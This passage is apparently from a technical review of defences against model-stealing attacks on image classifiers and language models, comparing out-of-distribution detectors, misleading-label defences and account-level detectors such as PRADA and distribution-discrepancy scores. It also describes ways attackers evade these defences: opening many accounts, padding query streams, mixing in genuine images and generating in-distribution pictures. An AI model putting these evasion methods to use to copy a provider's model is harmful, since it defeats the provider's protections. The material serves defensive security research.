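Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect than far-OOD ones, although CIFAR-100 is an exception. Zhang and colleagues also found that near-OOD detection has improved more slowly, perhaps because researchers mostly designed their methods for far-OOD data. They found no method that was best on every dataset. They left outlier exposure out of the 1,000-class test partly because it was hard to find outliers that didn't overlap with the test data. A provider of a general classifier would have the same trouble.

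The Ensemble of Diverse Models protected a CIFAR-10 target less against CIFAR-100 pictures than it protected a digit classifier against pictures of clothing. This may be partly because CIFAR-100 pictures are near-OOD for the CIFAR-10 target, while pictures of clothing are much further from the digit classifier's training data.

These benchmarks are still in use. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) uses OpenOOD to compare ways of training a classifier, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same suites. For the ImageNet tests, OpenOOD's designers sorted datasets into near and far by how hard they were to detect, because there is no obvious way to judge similarity to a thousand varied classes. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) is a benchmark for medical images.

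Recent detectors score almost perfectly on some far-OOD tests. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector that uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its AUROC was 100 per cent for handwritten digits and 91.8 per cent for CIFAR-100 pictures. With ImageNet as the familiar data, it was 96.7 per cent for textures, but only 84.2 per cent for NINCO, a hand-picked set of difficult pictures. An attacker who knew a provider used such a detector would presumably send near-OOD pictures.

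The benchmarks also use datasets that were not chosen to fool the detector being tested. Zhang and colleagues caution that adversarial attacks can easily compromise existing detectors. A high far-OOD score is therefore not good evidence of protection against data-free attacks, whose generators may learn to evade a detector.

### Why a classifier's confidence misses so much

An AUROC of 80 or 90 per cent can make a detector look more useful than it is, because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no provider would accept. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 ImageNet classifiers with thresholds that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of ID inputs. The MSP and similar scores detected fewer than 40 per cent of OOD inputs on average, which is roughly what Atli and colleagues found for the MSP on birds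 and CIFAR-10.

Li and colleagues argue that better scoring rules can't fix this, because the classifier never learned the distinctions a detector needs. A model can separate cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes a truck from a dog. If some of a dog's features resemble those the model uses to recognise trucks, it may label the dog a truck with high confidence. Low confidence indicates that an input is ambiguous between the model's classes, which is different from belonging to none of them.

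Detectors that use distances between features have a similar problem. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether it could detect dogs as out-of-distribution. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7 per cent, barely above guessing, because telling the three training classes apart did not require the features that separate dogs from cats.

Detection improves slowly as models get larger. For each model, Li and colleagues estimated the best result any feature-based detector could reach by training a linear classifier directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. For the largest model, pretrained on internet-scale data, this estimate was still more than 5 points short of perfect on difficult near-OOD images, and the actual detectors did worse.

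The binary filter of Atli and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it learns from both kinds of picture. Li and colleagues accept that a model with an extra class for "anything else" can work if the training examples for that class are representative of the OOD inputs the model will receive. But a defender has to choose those examples before knowing what the attacker will send.

### Does one set of outliers prepare a detector for another?

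The filter that Atli and colleagues trained on ImageNet pictures worked about as well against queries from OpenImages. Its rates were the same on four targets, and on Caltech-256 it caught 61 per cent of queries instead of 63. This is a fairly easy test because, although the two sets shared no pictures, both consist of varied photographs of everyday things.

In their tests, Kariyappa and Qureshi and later Kariyappa and colleagues paired outliers and attack pictures of varying similarity:

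| Defence | Target's task | Defender's outliers | Attacker's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Misinformation | Handwritten digits | Japanese characters | Handwritten letters |
| Adaptive Misinformation | Clothing | Japanese characters | Handwritten letters and digits |
| Adaptive Misinformation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 17 kinds of flower | Indoor scenes | ImageNet |
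| Ensemble of Diverse Models | Handwritten digits | Japanese characters | Clothing |
| Ensemble of Diverse Models | Clothing | Japanese characters | Handwritten digits |
| Ensemble of Diverse Models | CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | CIFAR-100 |
| Ensemble of Diverse Models | CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | CIFAR-10 |
| Ensemble of Diverse Models | 17 kinds of flower | ImageNet | Indoor scenes |

In most of these rows, the attacker's pictures are the same general kind as the outliers, such as handwriting or small photographs of objects. The best evidence that the training transfers to other kinds of pictures is the ensemble's result on digits, where training on Japanese characters protected the target against pictures of shoes and shirts.

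Research on OOD detection in general is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues found that training on outlier data helps mainly when the test inputs resemble those outliers. Their outliers for CIFAR-100 came from 597 ImageNet classes, which resemble one of the near-OOD test sets, and outlier exposure gave the best near-OOD score. On far-OOD data, several methods that used no outliers did better than outlier exposure. *RankOOD* (2025), which trains a classifier on the order in which it ranks classes, also reports better far-OOD results on CIFAR-100 than every outlier-exposure method in its comparison.

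Li and colleagues showed in a small experiment how narrow the effect can be. They trained a classifier to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class for everything else, using only cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. The model correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, since they look something like cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

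An attacker doesn't know which outliers the defender chose, but could send several kinds of pictures and keep using whichever kind produces the best surrogate. A defender would therefore benefit from including a wide variety of outliers, especially near-OOD ones, although a wider variety is more likely to include pictures like those that customers send.

### When detection is possible in principle

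Some of these limits would apply to any detector. Fang and Li (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs reliably. They also give conditions under which learning is possible, and note that some of the assumptions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study a detector that learns only from in-distribution examples. Perfect detection is impossible if ordinary and OOD inputs can be identical. This is roughly the case with Caltech-256, where an attacker and a customer could send the same photograph.

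They also prove that detection can be impossible even if ordinary and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs never overlap. Any finite set of training pictures fits infinitely many distributions, so a picture that falls between two examples could be ordinary under one distribution and OOD under another. More data doesn't solve this problem if OOD inputs can be arbitrarily close to ordinary ones.

Detection becomes learnable if every OOD input is more than a distance $\tau$ from every possible ordinary input. Any input within $\tau$ of a training example must then be ordinary. The detector can accept all such inputs and flag the rest, so it never misses an OOD input. It raises many false alarms at first, but these become rarer as the training set grows. If the ordinary inputs also fit within a region of known size, the defender can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

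This is a theoretical reason to expect far-OOD detection to be easier, but it assumes that the gap exists and that the defender knows its size. In model stealing, the attacker can close the gap by choosing pictures closer to the target model's task.

"Learnable" also has a weak meaning here. Garov and Chaudhuri define a detector's error as a weighted average of its two kinds of mistake,

$$(1-\alpha)\,R_{in}+\alpha\,R_{out},$$

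where $\alpha$ is the share of inputs that are OOD, $R_{in}$ is the false-alarm rate and $R_{out}$ is the share of OOD inputs missed. If 1 per cent of queries are attacks, the bird filter has an error of 7 per cent, while a detector that flags nothing has an error of 1 per cent. On this measure the provider should switch the filter off. Using it makes sense only if misleading one attack query is worth misleading seven or more customers' queries.

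### Which customers get the wrong answers

Detectors tend to mistake unusual pictures of familiar things for pictures of new things, so customers who send unusual pictures get more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues added three kinds of image to the ordinary ImageNet queries: images with blur and other damage, drawings and other changes of style, and newly collected photographs of the same classes. They counted all of these as ID, because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. The MSP's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0 to 60.8 per cent, and most other detectors lost more than 10 points.

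Clear images of known classes can also cause false alarms. A photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a cup, each of which is an ImageNet class. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were much less certain about images with several correct labels. When they tried to separate these images from truly OOD ones, the AUROC was only about 60 per cent. Rare inputs can cause false alarms too, because a breed with few training examples can look like an outlier even though the target has a class for it.

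Outlier exposure can make the target's answers worse for the same customers, even if the detector doesn't flag them. In a test by Li and colleagues, it lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on shifted inputs by more than 10 per cent, probably because training the model to have low confidence on one set of unfamiliar pictures also lowered its confidence on unusual versions of familiar ones.

A low average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. Suppose a service that classifies skin lesions has an average false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Nine-tenths of its queries come from clinics whose cameras resemble those used for the training data, and the detector flags 1 per cent of them. It must then flag 41 per cent of the remaining queries to produce the 5 per cent average. A clinic with an older camera would get misinformation for about two pictures in five. Sending a picture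 again wouldn't help, because Adaptive Misinformation gives the same answer to the same input.

Atli and colleagues discuss DAWN, a related technique that occasionally returns false answers to leave a recognisable mark, or watermark, in any surrogate trained on them. They say that deliberately false answers may be unacceptable in uses such as malware detection. The objection is probably stronger for Adaptive Misinformation, because its false answers go to the most unusual inputs. A new kind of malware may look unlike anything in the training data, so the defence could label a dangerous file harmless. The provider could instead refuse to answer flagged queries, but the attacker would then know which queries to leave out of the surrogate's training data.

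## Does judging whole accounts work better than judging single queries?

A detector that is too unreliable to judge a single query can still judge an account well, because an attacker has to send thousands of queries and the detector can combine evidence from all of them. In experiments where each attacker uses one account and queries with unrelated pictures, judging whole accounts has left surrogate models little more accurate than guessing. It works less well when the queries resemble ordinary traffic or the attacker can open many accounts.

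### How the evidence adds up

Suppose a detector flags 60 per cent of an attacker's queries and 10 per cent of an ordinary customer's. If the server misleads on every flag, the customer gets one wrong answer in ten. But after 50 queries, the attacker has about 30 flags and the customer about 5. If the provider treats an account as hostile when it has at least 15 flags in 50 queries, and the flags are independent, the chance of wrongly accusing a customer is

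$$\sum_{k=15}^{50}\binom{50}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{50-k}\approx 0.00007,$$

or about 1 in 13,500. The chance of missing the attacker is about 1 in 220,000. Busy customers face the test repeatedly, though. One who sends 5,000 queries goes through 100 batches of 50, which raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 0.7 per cent.

Judging whole accounts works less well when the detector's errors aren't independent. Pooling queries averages out random errors, but the errors for the clinic with an older camera all have the same cause. The detector flagged 41 per cent of the clinic's pictures, so about 96 per cent of its batches would have 15 flags or more, and the clinic would now get misinformation for nearly every picture.

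### PRADA: how far apart are the queries?

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early account-level detector that measures the distances between a client's queries. When a picture arrives, the server finds its distance to the nearest stored query with the same predicted class. To save space, the server stores only pictures that aren't too close to those it already has.

Once it has more than 100 distances, the server discards extreme values and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It uses the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

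$$W=\frac{\big(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2},$$

where $x_{(i)}$ are the distances in order of size, $\bar x$ is their mean and $a_i$ are constants based on what a normal sample would look like. $W$ is near 1 for a good fit, and the server raises an alarm if it falls below a threshold.

PRADA relies on the distances between ordinary queries being close to normally distributed, as distances between random points in a bounded space are. But Jacobian-based augmentation moves each image by a fixed step, so many of the distances are nearly equal and the distribution has spikes. On a digit classifier, PRADA detected this attack after 120 queries, the first 100 of which were the attacker's real seed images. It raised no false alarms for the simulated customers.

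Attacks on traffic-sign models were harder to detect. One attack that used larger, random steps went undetected at the threshold that gave no false alarms. A stricter threshold caught it but also caused many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached.

PRADA never compares queries with the target's training data. If an attacker sends real photographs from another task, the distances between them can look as natural as those between a customer's photographs. *PRADA* reports detecting all earlier attacks, but Knockoff Nets was not among those tested. When *D-ADD* tested PRADA on CIFAR-100 queries to a CIFAR-10 target, the distributions of distances for the two datasets were hard to tell apart.

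### Comparing an account with the training data

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* that single-query detection fails because some customers' queries look less like the training data than some attack queries do. They make the weaker assumption that customers' queries are closer to the training data overall and that the target model's internal features capture the difference.

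Before the service opens, the provider records the mean $\mu^r_c$ and covariance $\Sigma^r_c$ of the training pictures' features for each class $c$. It then keeps a sliding window of each account's latest $N$ queries, storing their features and predicted classes. When a new query arrives, the server groups the window by predicted class, computes the same statistics for each group ($\mu^a_c$ and $\Sigma^a_c$), and measures the squared Fréchet distance between the two:

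$$d_c=\lVert\mu^r_c-\mu^a_c\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big[\Sigma^r_c+\Sigma^a_c-2\big(\Sigma^r_c\Sigma^a_c\big)^{1/2}\Big].$$

With only one feature, this distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the training Pomeranians have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A customer's queries that the target labels Pomeranian have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so their distance from the training Pomeranians is 1.25. An attacker's cats that the target labels Pomeranian have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, so their distance is 17.

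The account's score weights each class by its share of the window:

$$\mathrm{score}=\sum_c\frac{|X_c|}{N}\,d_c,$$

where $|X_c|$ is the number of queries in the window that the target assigns to class $c$. If 12 of the attacker's 16 queries get the label Pomeranian, at a distance of 17, and 4 get pug, at a distance of 9, the score is 15. When the score exceeds a threshold, the server replaces the answer with a random label, or with random probabilities if it normally returns soft labels.

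Comparing queries with the training data one class at a time protects specialised customers. A pug breeder sends only photos of pugs, which differ from the average of all dog breeds but resemble the pugs in the training data. When Mei and colleagues compared all the classes together, detection was poor for customers who used only a few classes.

The covariances probably add little to the score when the window is short. With eight queries and ten classes, most groups contain only one or two pictures, and a single picture has no spread to measure. The score is then close to an average of squared distances from the class centres.

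### How much does the account score improve detection?

Mei and colleagues set each detector to accept 95 per cent of ordinary queries and measured how many attack queries it also accepted. The table gives that percentage, so lower is better:

| Target's task | Attacker's pictures | MSP | PRADA | Account score | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 5.3% | 95.6% | 0% | 8 |
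| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 90.6% | 95.2% | 0% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 95.5% | 0% | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.1% | 70.2% | 11.1% | 256 |
| 17 kinds of flower | Indoor scenes | 51.2% | 17.7% | 0% | 32 |

PRADA did no better than chance on the first three tasks. The account score made no errors on four of the five tasks, but it had two advantages over the MSP in this comparison, because it used a different measure and several queries.

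On CIFAR-10, the MSP flagged about 66 per cent of attack queries and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. If a provider acted only when at least three of eight queries were flagged, and the flags were independent, it would catch about 98 per cent of attack batches and wrongly flag 0.6 per cent of ordinary ones. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from pooling alone. On clothing, the MSP flagged only 9 per cent of attack queries, so pooling eight would hardly help, and the feature distances must account for most of the improvement.

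Attacks are harder to detect when customers' pictures differ from the training data. When customers' digits came from a different collection, the US Postal Service's, the score missed 8 per cent of attack queries, and 14 per cent when customers sent only three of the ten digits. In the equivalent test on CIFAR-10, it missed 1 to 2 per cent. *D-ADD*, a longer paper by the same group, reduces the effect by moving each query's features towards the centres of the classes to which the target model gives a high probability. This cut the share of attack queries missed to 2 per cent for the postal digits and let the CIFAR-100 detector use a window of 32 instead of 256, but the share missed in the CIFAR-10 test rose to between 3 and 6 per cent.

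Each of these results uses a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of the customers in that test. In practice, the provider sets the threshold using its own test images, so a customer with unusual images could be wrongly flagged much more often.

### What happens to the surrogates?

Mei and colleagues then trained surrogates on the answers. Each cell gives surrogate accuracy without and with the defence:

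| Target's task | Knockoff Nets, soft labels | DFME, soft labels | DFMS, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.2% → 12.1% | 98.9% → 10.3% | 98.0% → 10.1% |
| Clothing | 48.7% → 10.2% | 87.5% → 10.2% | 73.8% → 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1% → 10.3% | 91.1% → 10.5% | 89.0% → 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.3% → 5.2% | 52.3% → 1.1% | 68.7% → 1.3% |
| 17 kinds of flower | 82.4% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 5.9% | 67.1% → 5.7% |

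Nearly all surrogates trained on the defended target's answers were about as accurate as random guessing, even with the data-free hard-label attack that defeated most other defences. The target's accuracy fell by at most 0.09 points. Once an account's score is too high, even an ordinary-looking query gets a random label, whereas Adaptive Misinformation would return the target's real prediction.

The size of the advantage over other defences is less certain. The paper's figures for Adaptive Misinformation and the Ensemble of Diverse Models match those from the 2021 test, although its undefended surrogates are different. The loss of accuracy was also measured on customers who send only test images from the target's own dataset.

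An attacker can try to lower the score by mixing genuine images in with the proxy images. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 10.6 per cent accuracy with 500 genuine images in the mix and 25.9 per cent with 5,000, but a surrogate trained on the 5,000 genuine images alone reached 70.8 per cent.

Short windows limit this trick. Suppose the attacker has $H$ genuine images and escapes whenever they make up at least $x$ per cent of the window. By Mei and colleagues' analysis, the number of queries that get through is

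$$H\cdot\min\big(N,\lceil 100/x\rceil\big).$$

With 500 images and $x$ at 2 per cent, that is 4,000 queries for a window of 8 and 25,000 for a window of 64. But a longer window gives more reliable statistics, so the provider has to balance reliability against the number of queries.

### Language models and the meaning of "ordinary"

Attackers also copy language models, by collecting a model's written answers and training a smaller model on them. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, look for such attacks by comparing a batch of incoming queries with past ordinary traffic. An encoder turns each query into a list of numbers, and the detector computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two batches. If $k$ measures how similar two queries are, the squared MMD is

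$$\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)},$$

where the bars are averages over pairs, $x$ and $x'$ come from one batch and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. It is near zero when queries are as similar across the batches as within them. Comparisons between batches of ordinary traffic provide the threshold, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

With batches of 1,500 queries, the detector caught every batch made up entirely of attack queries and wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of ordinary batches. But the attack and ordinary queries came from different sources. In some tests, the attacker sent text based on Wikipedia to a service that normally received film reviews.

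A benchmark published in October 2026 by some of the same researchers, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reports less favourable results. It tested MMD, PRADA and SEAT. SEAT uses an encoder trained adversarially to recognise similar queries, and relies on extraction queries having a different pattern of similarity from ordinary ones (*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, 2025). All three detectors judged batches of 50 queries, using thresholds the researchers had set on ordinary traffic.

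The benchmark reports results for two ways of choosing queries. SeqKD takes them from a fixed pool, where 80 per cent are prompts that people sent to chatbots and the rest are questions from public datasets. QEDKS starts with three seed questions and generates nearly 1,000 more from templates and follow-up questions.

| Detector | SeqKD batches detected | QEDKS batches detected | Ordinary batches flagged |
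|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |

Four ordinary batches are far too few to measure a false-alarm rate, since a detector that wrongly flagged half of all ordinary batches would still pass all four about 6 per cent of the time. The difference between the attacks is much clearer, as MMD and SEAT flag the generated questions but almost never the natural ones. Three of the benchmark's other attacks should also go undetected, because they take their queries from the same pool as SeqKD and differ only in how they train the surrogate, which a query detector can't detect.

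Hiding doesn't seem to weaken the attack much, either. SeqKD's surrogate averaged 61.1 per cent on six test tasks, against 59.1 for QEDKS. That comparison is weak evidence, because SeqKD's score hardly changed between 100 and 10,000 queries, and the surrogate probably had much of its ability before the attack.

A general-purpose language model, unlike a dog-breed classifier, is meant to answer questions about almost anything, and its training data cover nearly every subject. For such a model, "in-distribution" can really only mean similar to what its customers usually ask, which is how the MMD detector uses the idea. What customers usually ask depends on who they are and changes over time. A company that uses a template to ask about every product in its catalogue could look more suspicious than an attacker who reuses real people's prompts. A language model with a single narrow purpose would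 be easier to protect because, as with a traffic-sign classifier, its legitimate queries cover a narrow range.

### One attacker with many accounts

Account-level detection assumes that the provider can tell which queries come from the same attacker. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough accounts can evade PRADA. *D-ADD* argues that its short windows would force such an attacker to use thousands of accounts. The paper assumes that Knockoff Nets needs 6 million queries, but the paper's own tests used at most 60,000. An attacker who abandoned each account after 64 queries could send 50,000 queries from about 780 accounts, while a data-free attack with 20 million queries would need more than 300,000 accounts.

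*D-ADD* fills each new account's window with training images so that customers don't get random labels at the start. This also protects an attacker's first few queries, because they are judged alongside genuine ones. The provider could limit how many accounts one person can open, or shorten the window, though a shorter window would make detection somewhat less reliable.

Another option is to ignore account boundaries and test the combined traffic. In the MMD paper, the detector flagged 93.7 per cent of 1,500-query batches when attack queries made up 10 per cent of the batch, and 59.0 per cent when they made up 5 per cent. The test didn't include smaller shares, such as 1 per cent. An alarm about mixed traffic doesn't identify the attacker, so it may justify an investigation, but giving misleading labels to everyone in the batch would mostly harm customers.

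An attacker with a single account can instead add harmless queries until the statistics look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimate that escaping PRADA this way takes at least 3 to 10 times as many extra queries as the attack itself. Their attempts to produce suitable images from random noise failed.

### What it costs ordinary customers

Judging whole accounts requires the provider to keep a history for each one, which was one reason Kariyappa and Qureshi chose to judge each query separately. The storage needn't be large. Mei and colleagues estimate that a window of 64 queries takes up 64 kilobytes, so a gigabyte would hold about 16,000 accounts. They estimate the delay at less than 5 milliseconds per query. PRADA stores the pictures themselves, and needed about 30 megabytes for a customer who had sent 6,000 pictures to a traffic-sign model. Customers with confidential images may object to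 either kind of record.

Mistakes also have worse consequences when a defence judges whole accounts. Suppose a kennel that normally uploads photographs starts sending old drawings of dogs. Adaptive Misinformation would give wrong answers for the drawings it flagged. An account-level defence could give random labels for everything, including clear photographs, until enough ordinary queries had replaced the drawings in the window. A shorter window recovers sooner but reacts to a smaller change. Juuti and colleagues suggest returning the second or third most likely class to a suspected attacker, but a wrongly accused customer would find this just as hard to notice as an attacker would.

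The experiments give little idea of how often this would happen, because they use public datasets in place of customers' queries. By design, the October benchmark used models with openly available weights rather than commercial services, so its results don't show whether any commercial provider gives misleading answers to suspected copiers.

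## What happens when the attacker queries with in-distribution data?

An attacker who queries with in-distribution (ID) data gets true answers about as often as an ordinary customer does. The defence has to answer such queries correctly because it can't tell from a photograph of a Pomeranian whether the sender wants to know the breed or copy the classifier. How much this matters depends on how easily attackers can find ID data and how much they still gain from the target once they have it.

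### Why the labels stay correct

Suppose an attacker collects dog photographs from the same mix of sources as the classifier's customers. A detector that uses only the picture will flag the attacker's photographs as often as the customers', so if its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, at most about 5 per cent of the attacker's labels will be misleading.

The loss is probably smaller than that, because the target would have got some of the flagged pictures wrong anyway. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made a CIFAR-10 target give false answers whenever its confidence was low. With a threshold that flagged 4.7 per cent of ordinary test pictures, the target's accuracy fell from 95.5 to 93.2 per cent. An attacker who sent the same kind of pictures would lose 2.3 points of label accuracy.

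The defender's goal limits the defence. Kariyappa and Qureshi require accuracy on in-distribution (ID) inputs to stay at or above a threshold $T$, so an attacker who has ID inputs will get labels of the same accuracy.

Most attackers' pictures will differ a little from customers' pictures. If customers' inputs follow a distribution $P$ and the attacker's follow $Q$, every detector satisfies

$$\text{detection rate}\;\le\;\text{false-alarm rate}+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

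where TV is the total variation distance, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a distance of 0.2, no detector can catch more than 25 per cent of the attacker's queries, however well the provider trains it.

Judging whole accounts doesn't remove the limit. If the attacker's queries are independent draws from $P$, a thousand of them look just like a thousand draws from the pool of all customers' queries. But an individual customer rarely sends a random sample of what everyone sends. A pug breeder sends pictures of pugs, so an account that covers every breed in the usual proportions might stand out, but so would a legitimate customer such as a chain of veterinary clinics.

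### A few genuine pictures among many others

An attacker may have some ID pictures and fill the rest of the query budget with out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Suppose they send 50,000 queries, 10 per cent of them ID, to a service whose detector has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent:

| Queries sent | Correct labels | Misleading labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
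| 5,000 ID and 45,000 OOD | 9,250 | 40,750 | 18.5% |
| 5,000 ID only | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

The 45,000 extra queries make the attack ten times as expensive and return 4,500 of the target's unaltered answers along with 40,500 misleading ones. This attacker would probably do better to send only the dog pictures, which they can do without recognising false labels, as long as they know which of their own pictures show dogs.

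A mixture also did far worse than the genuine images alone in Mei and colleagues' test, though their account-level defence spoiled the answers to genuine images as well.

### Is such an attacker undetectable?

Atli and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows the target's task and has enough unlabelled in-distribution data can be "virtually undetectable". They base this on their filter getting worse as the attacker's pictures became more like the target's training data. They didn't run an attack with in-distribution queries.

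In the worst case, they expect their filter to accept only 50 per cent of ordinary queries, because a binary classifier trained on two identical sets of pictures has to guess. A detector with an adjustable threshold could keep its false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, but it would then catch only 5 per cent of attack queries. They argue that the limit applies to every method that looks for OOD inputs. The inequality above supports this if the two distributions are identical, but how closely real attackers' queries match ordinary ones is an empirical question.

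The provider could instead charge customers upfront for more than 100,000 queries. Atli and colleagues say this would make it uneconomic to spread an attack over many accounts, but would also shut out customers who can't afford it. They add that identity checks and rate limits only slow an attacker down.

### Where attackers find in-distribution data

Public datasets are the easiest source of ID data. Chen and colleagues allow their attacker to use either ID or OOD data, and count FEMNIST, another collection of handwritten characters, as ID for a classifier trained on the MNIST digits. A detector can still distinguish between two collections of the same thing, as Mei and colleagues found with digits from the US Postal Service. But a provider that flagged digits from another collection would also flag many customers' digits.

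An attacker can get more in-distribution data from search engines and data vendors, at least for everyday subjects, and can use the target's answers to work out what to look for. When Atli and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using 100,000 ImageNet pictures, the surrogate did worst on classes that the target had rarely predicted. It recognised 79 per cent of horses, against the target's 96 per cent, and 84 per cent of deer, against 95 per cent. The researchers suggest that a realistic attacker would add pictures for those classes. An attacker who guesses that a class means "horse" can search for pictures of horses, which makes the queries more like the training data.

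Having in-distribution pictures seems to matter more than choosing carefully among them. Active learning methods try to choose the inputs most worth labelling. According to Shafran and colleagues, leading methods improve CIFAR-10 classifiers by up to 7 per cent when they can label a twentieth of the dataset, and by up to 5 per cent when they can label a tenth.

Image generators are a newer source of query images. A diffusion model can produce thousands of pictures from a written prompt, but earlier attacks relied on someone writing good prompts. In *Stealix*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) remove the need for that skill and for the names of the target's classes. Their method starts from seed images, evolves the prompts automatically, and trains the surrogate on the resulting pictures. One of their examples is a dataset of satellite images showing ten kinds of land, such as pasture, highways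 and rivers. They conclude that pre-trained generators may pose a greater risk than researchers had recognised. Hondru and Ionescu (2025), in *Towards few-call model stealing via active self-paced knowledge distillation*, also use diffusion-generated images, aiming to copy a model in few calls.

A generated image of a Pomeranian shows one of the target's classes, so it would probably get a high maximum softmax probability (MSP) and a true answer from Adaptive Misinformation. Yang and colleagues' check for traces of image generation might still detect it, but they tested that check on data-free attacks, whose images don't have to resemble real objects. Generators are likely to be less useful for specialised subjects that rarely appear in their training data.

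Random noise cannot replace any of these sources, even when the target is confident about it. Shafran and colleagues estimated what percentage of random images would count as in-distribution for CIFAR-10 if the target's confidence had to be above 90 per cent. They got 59 per cent with the ordinary softmax and 0.00001 per cent after halving the class scores before converting them to probabilities. The noise was just as meaningless either way, so the estimates mainly show how much a confidence test depends on calibration.

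An attacker stealing a language model may hardly need ID data. Shafran and colleagues also attacked a model trained on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was highly confident even about Wikipedia sentences and nonsensical strings of real words, which made them hard to separate from ordinary queries. False answers therefore did less harm to surrogates trained on such text. The researchers attribute this to the many common words that all three kinds of text share.

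### What is left to steal?

An attacker with thousands of unlabelled dog photographs could pay people to label them and train a classifier without querying the target model. Shafran and colleagues therefore argue that the threat from model stealing is often exaggerated. They say that for an attacker with in-distribution data, the target is only a "labeling oracle", a source of labels that the attacker could also buy elsewhere.

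They gave an attacker a random share of the target's own training inputs, without the labels, and no other queries. No defence was running. Surrogate accuracy was as follows:

| Share of training inputs | CIFAR-10 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| The target itself | 95.54% | 83.64% |

Ten per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 5,000 pictures, the number of ID queries in the mixed example above. In the earlier tests of Adaptive Misinformation on CIFAR-10, surrogates trained on 50,000 CIFAR-100 queries reached 75 to 77 per cent. The networks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a tenth as many queries can do at least as well if they are ID. Simple tasks need even less data. Five per cent of the training set was enough to successfully copy classifiers of house numbers and sentence sentiment.

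The researchers then compared surrogates trained on the target's soft labels, its hard labels and the true labels. All three reached nearly the same accuracy, and with 30 per cent of the training data they also learned at about the same speed. The target's probabilities therefore helped this attacker little more than correct labels would have.

The test favours that result because the attacker's pictures came from the target's training set. A classifier usually labels its own training pictures almost perfectly, so the target's labels were bound to be similar to the true ones. On new ID pictures the CIFAR-10 target is wrong about 4.5 per cent of the time, so a real attacker's labels would be slightly worse than the true ones, though probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

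#### When ID data are scarce

OOD queries matter much more to an attacker with few in-distribution pictures. When the attacker had 500 pictures from the CIFAR-10 training set (1 per cent of it) and added pictures of house numbers to bring the total to 50,000, the surrogate reached 75.33 per cent accuracy with soft labels and 68.14 per cent with hard ones. An attacker who already had half the training set gained at most 1.4 per cent by adding OOD queries.

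Misleading labels should therefore mainly hurt attackers who have few ID pictures. Shafran and colleagues tested this with the modified target described above. For each class, their false-answer module stores five reference points in a feature space and a statistical model of the scores that the target gives to members of that class. When the target has low confidence on a query, the module finds the nearest reference point, uses a fixed rule to switch from that point's class to a different one, and draws plausible scores for the new class. For example, a picture of a cat near a Pomeranian reference point might get convincing scores for pug, and similar cat pictures would get similar answers.

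These false answers made the extra queries useless or harmful, but the attacker's ID pictures kept most of their value. Surrogate accuracy therefore fell towards the level those pictures alone would have given, and sometimes below it.

However, the module substantially reduced the target's accuracy. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the most lenient threshold flagged 7.4 per cent of ordinary queries and lowered accuracy from 95.5 to 91.4 per cent. The next threshold lowered it to 84.1 per cent, and the strictest, which flagged nearly everything, to 2.3 per cent. The researchers present the module as a way to measure how much attacks depend on OOD answers, not as a defence. Their experiment supports the principle behind misleading labels, but it doesn't show that a provider could get the same effect while keeping the target acceptably accurate.

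#### What the labels are worth

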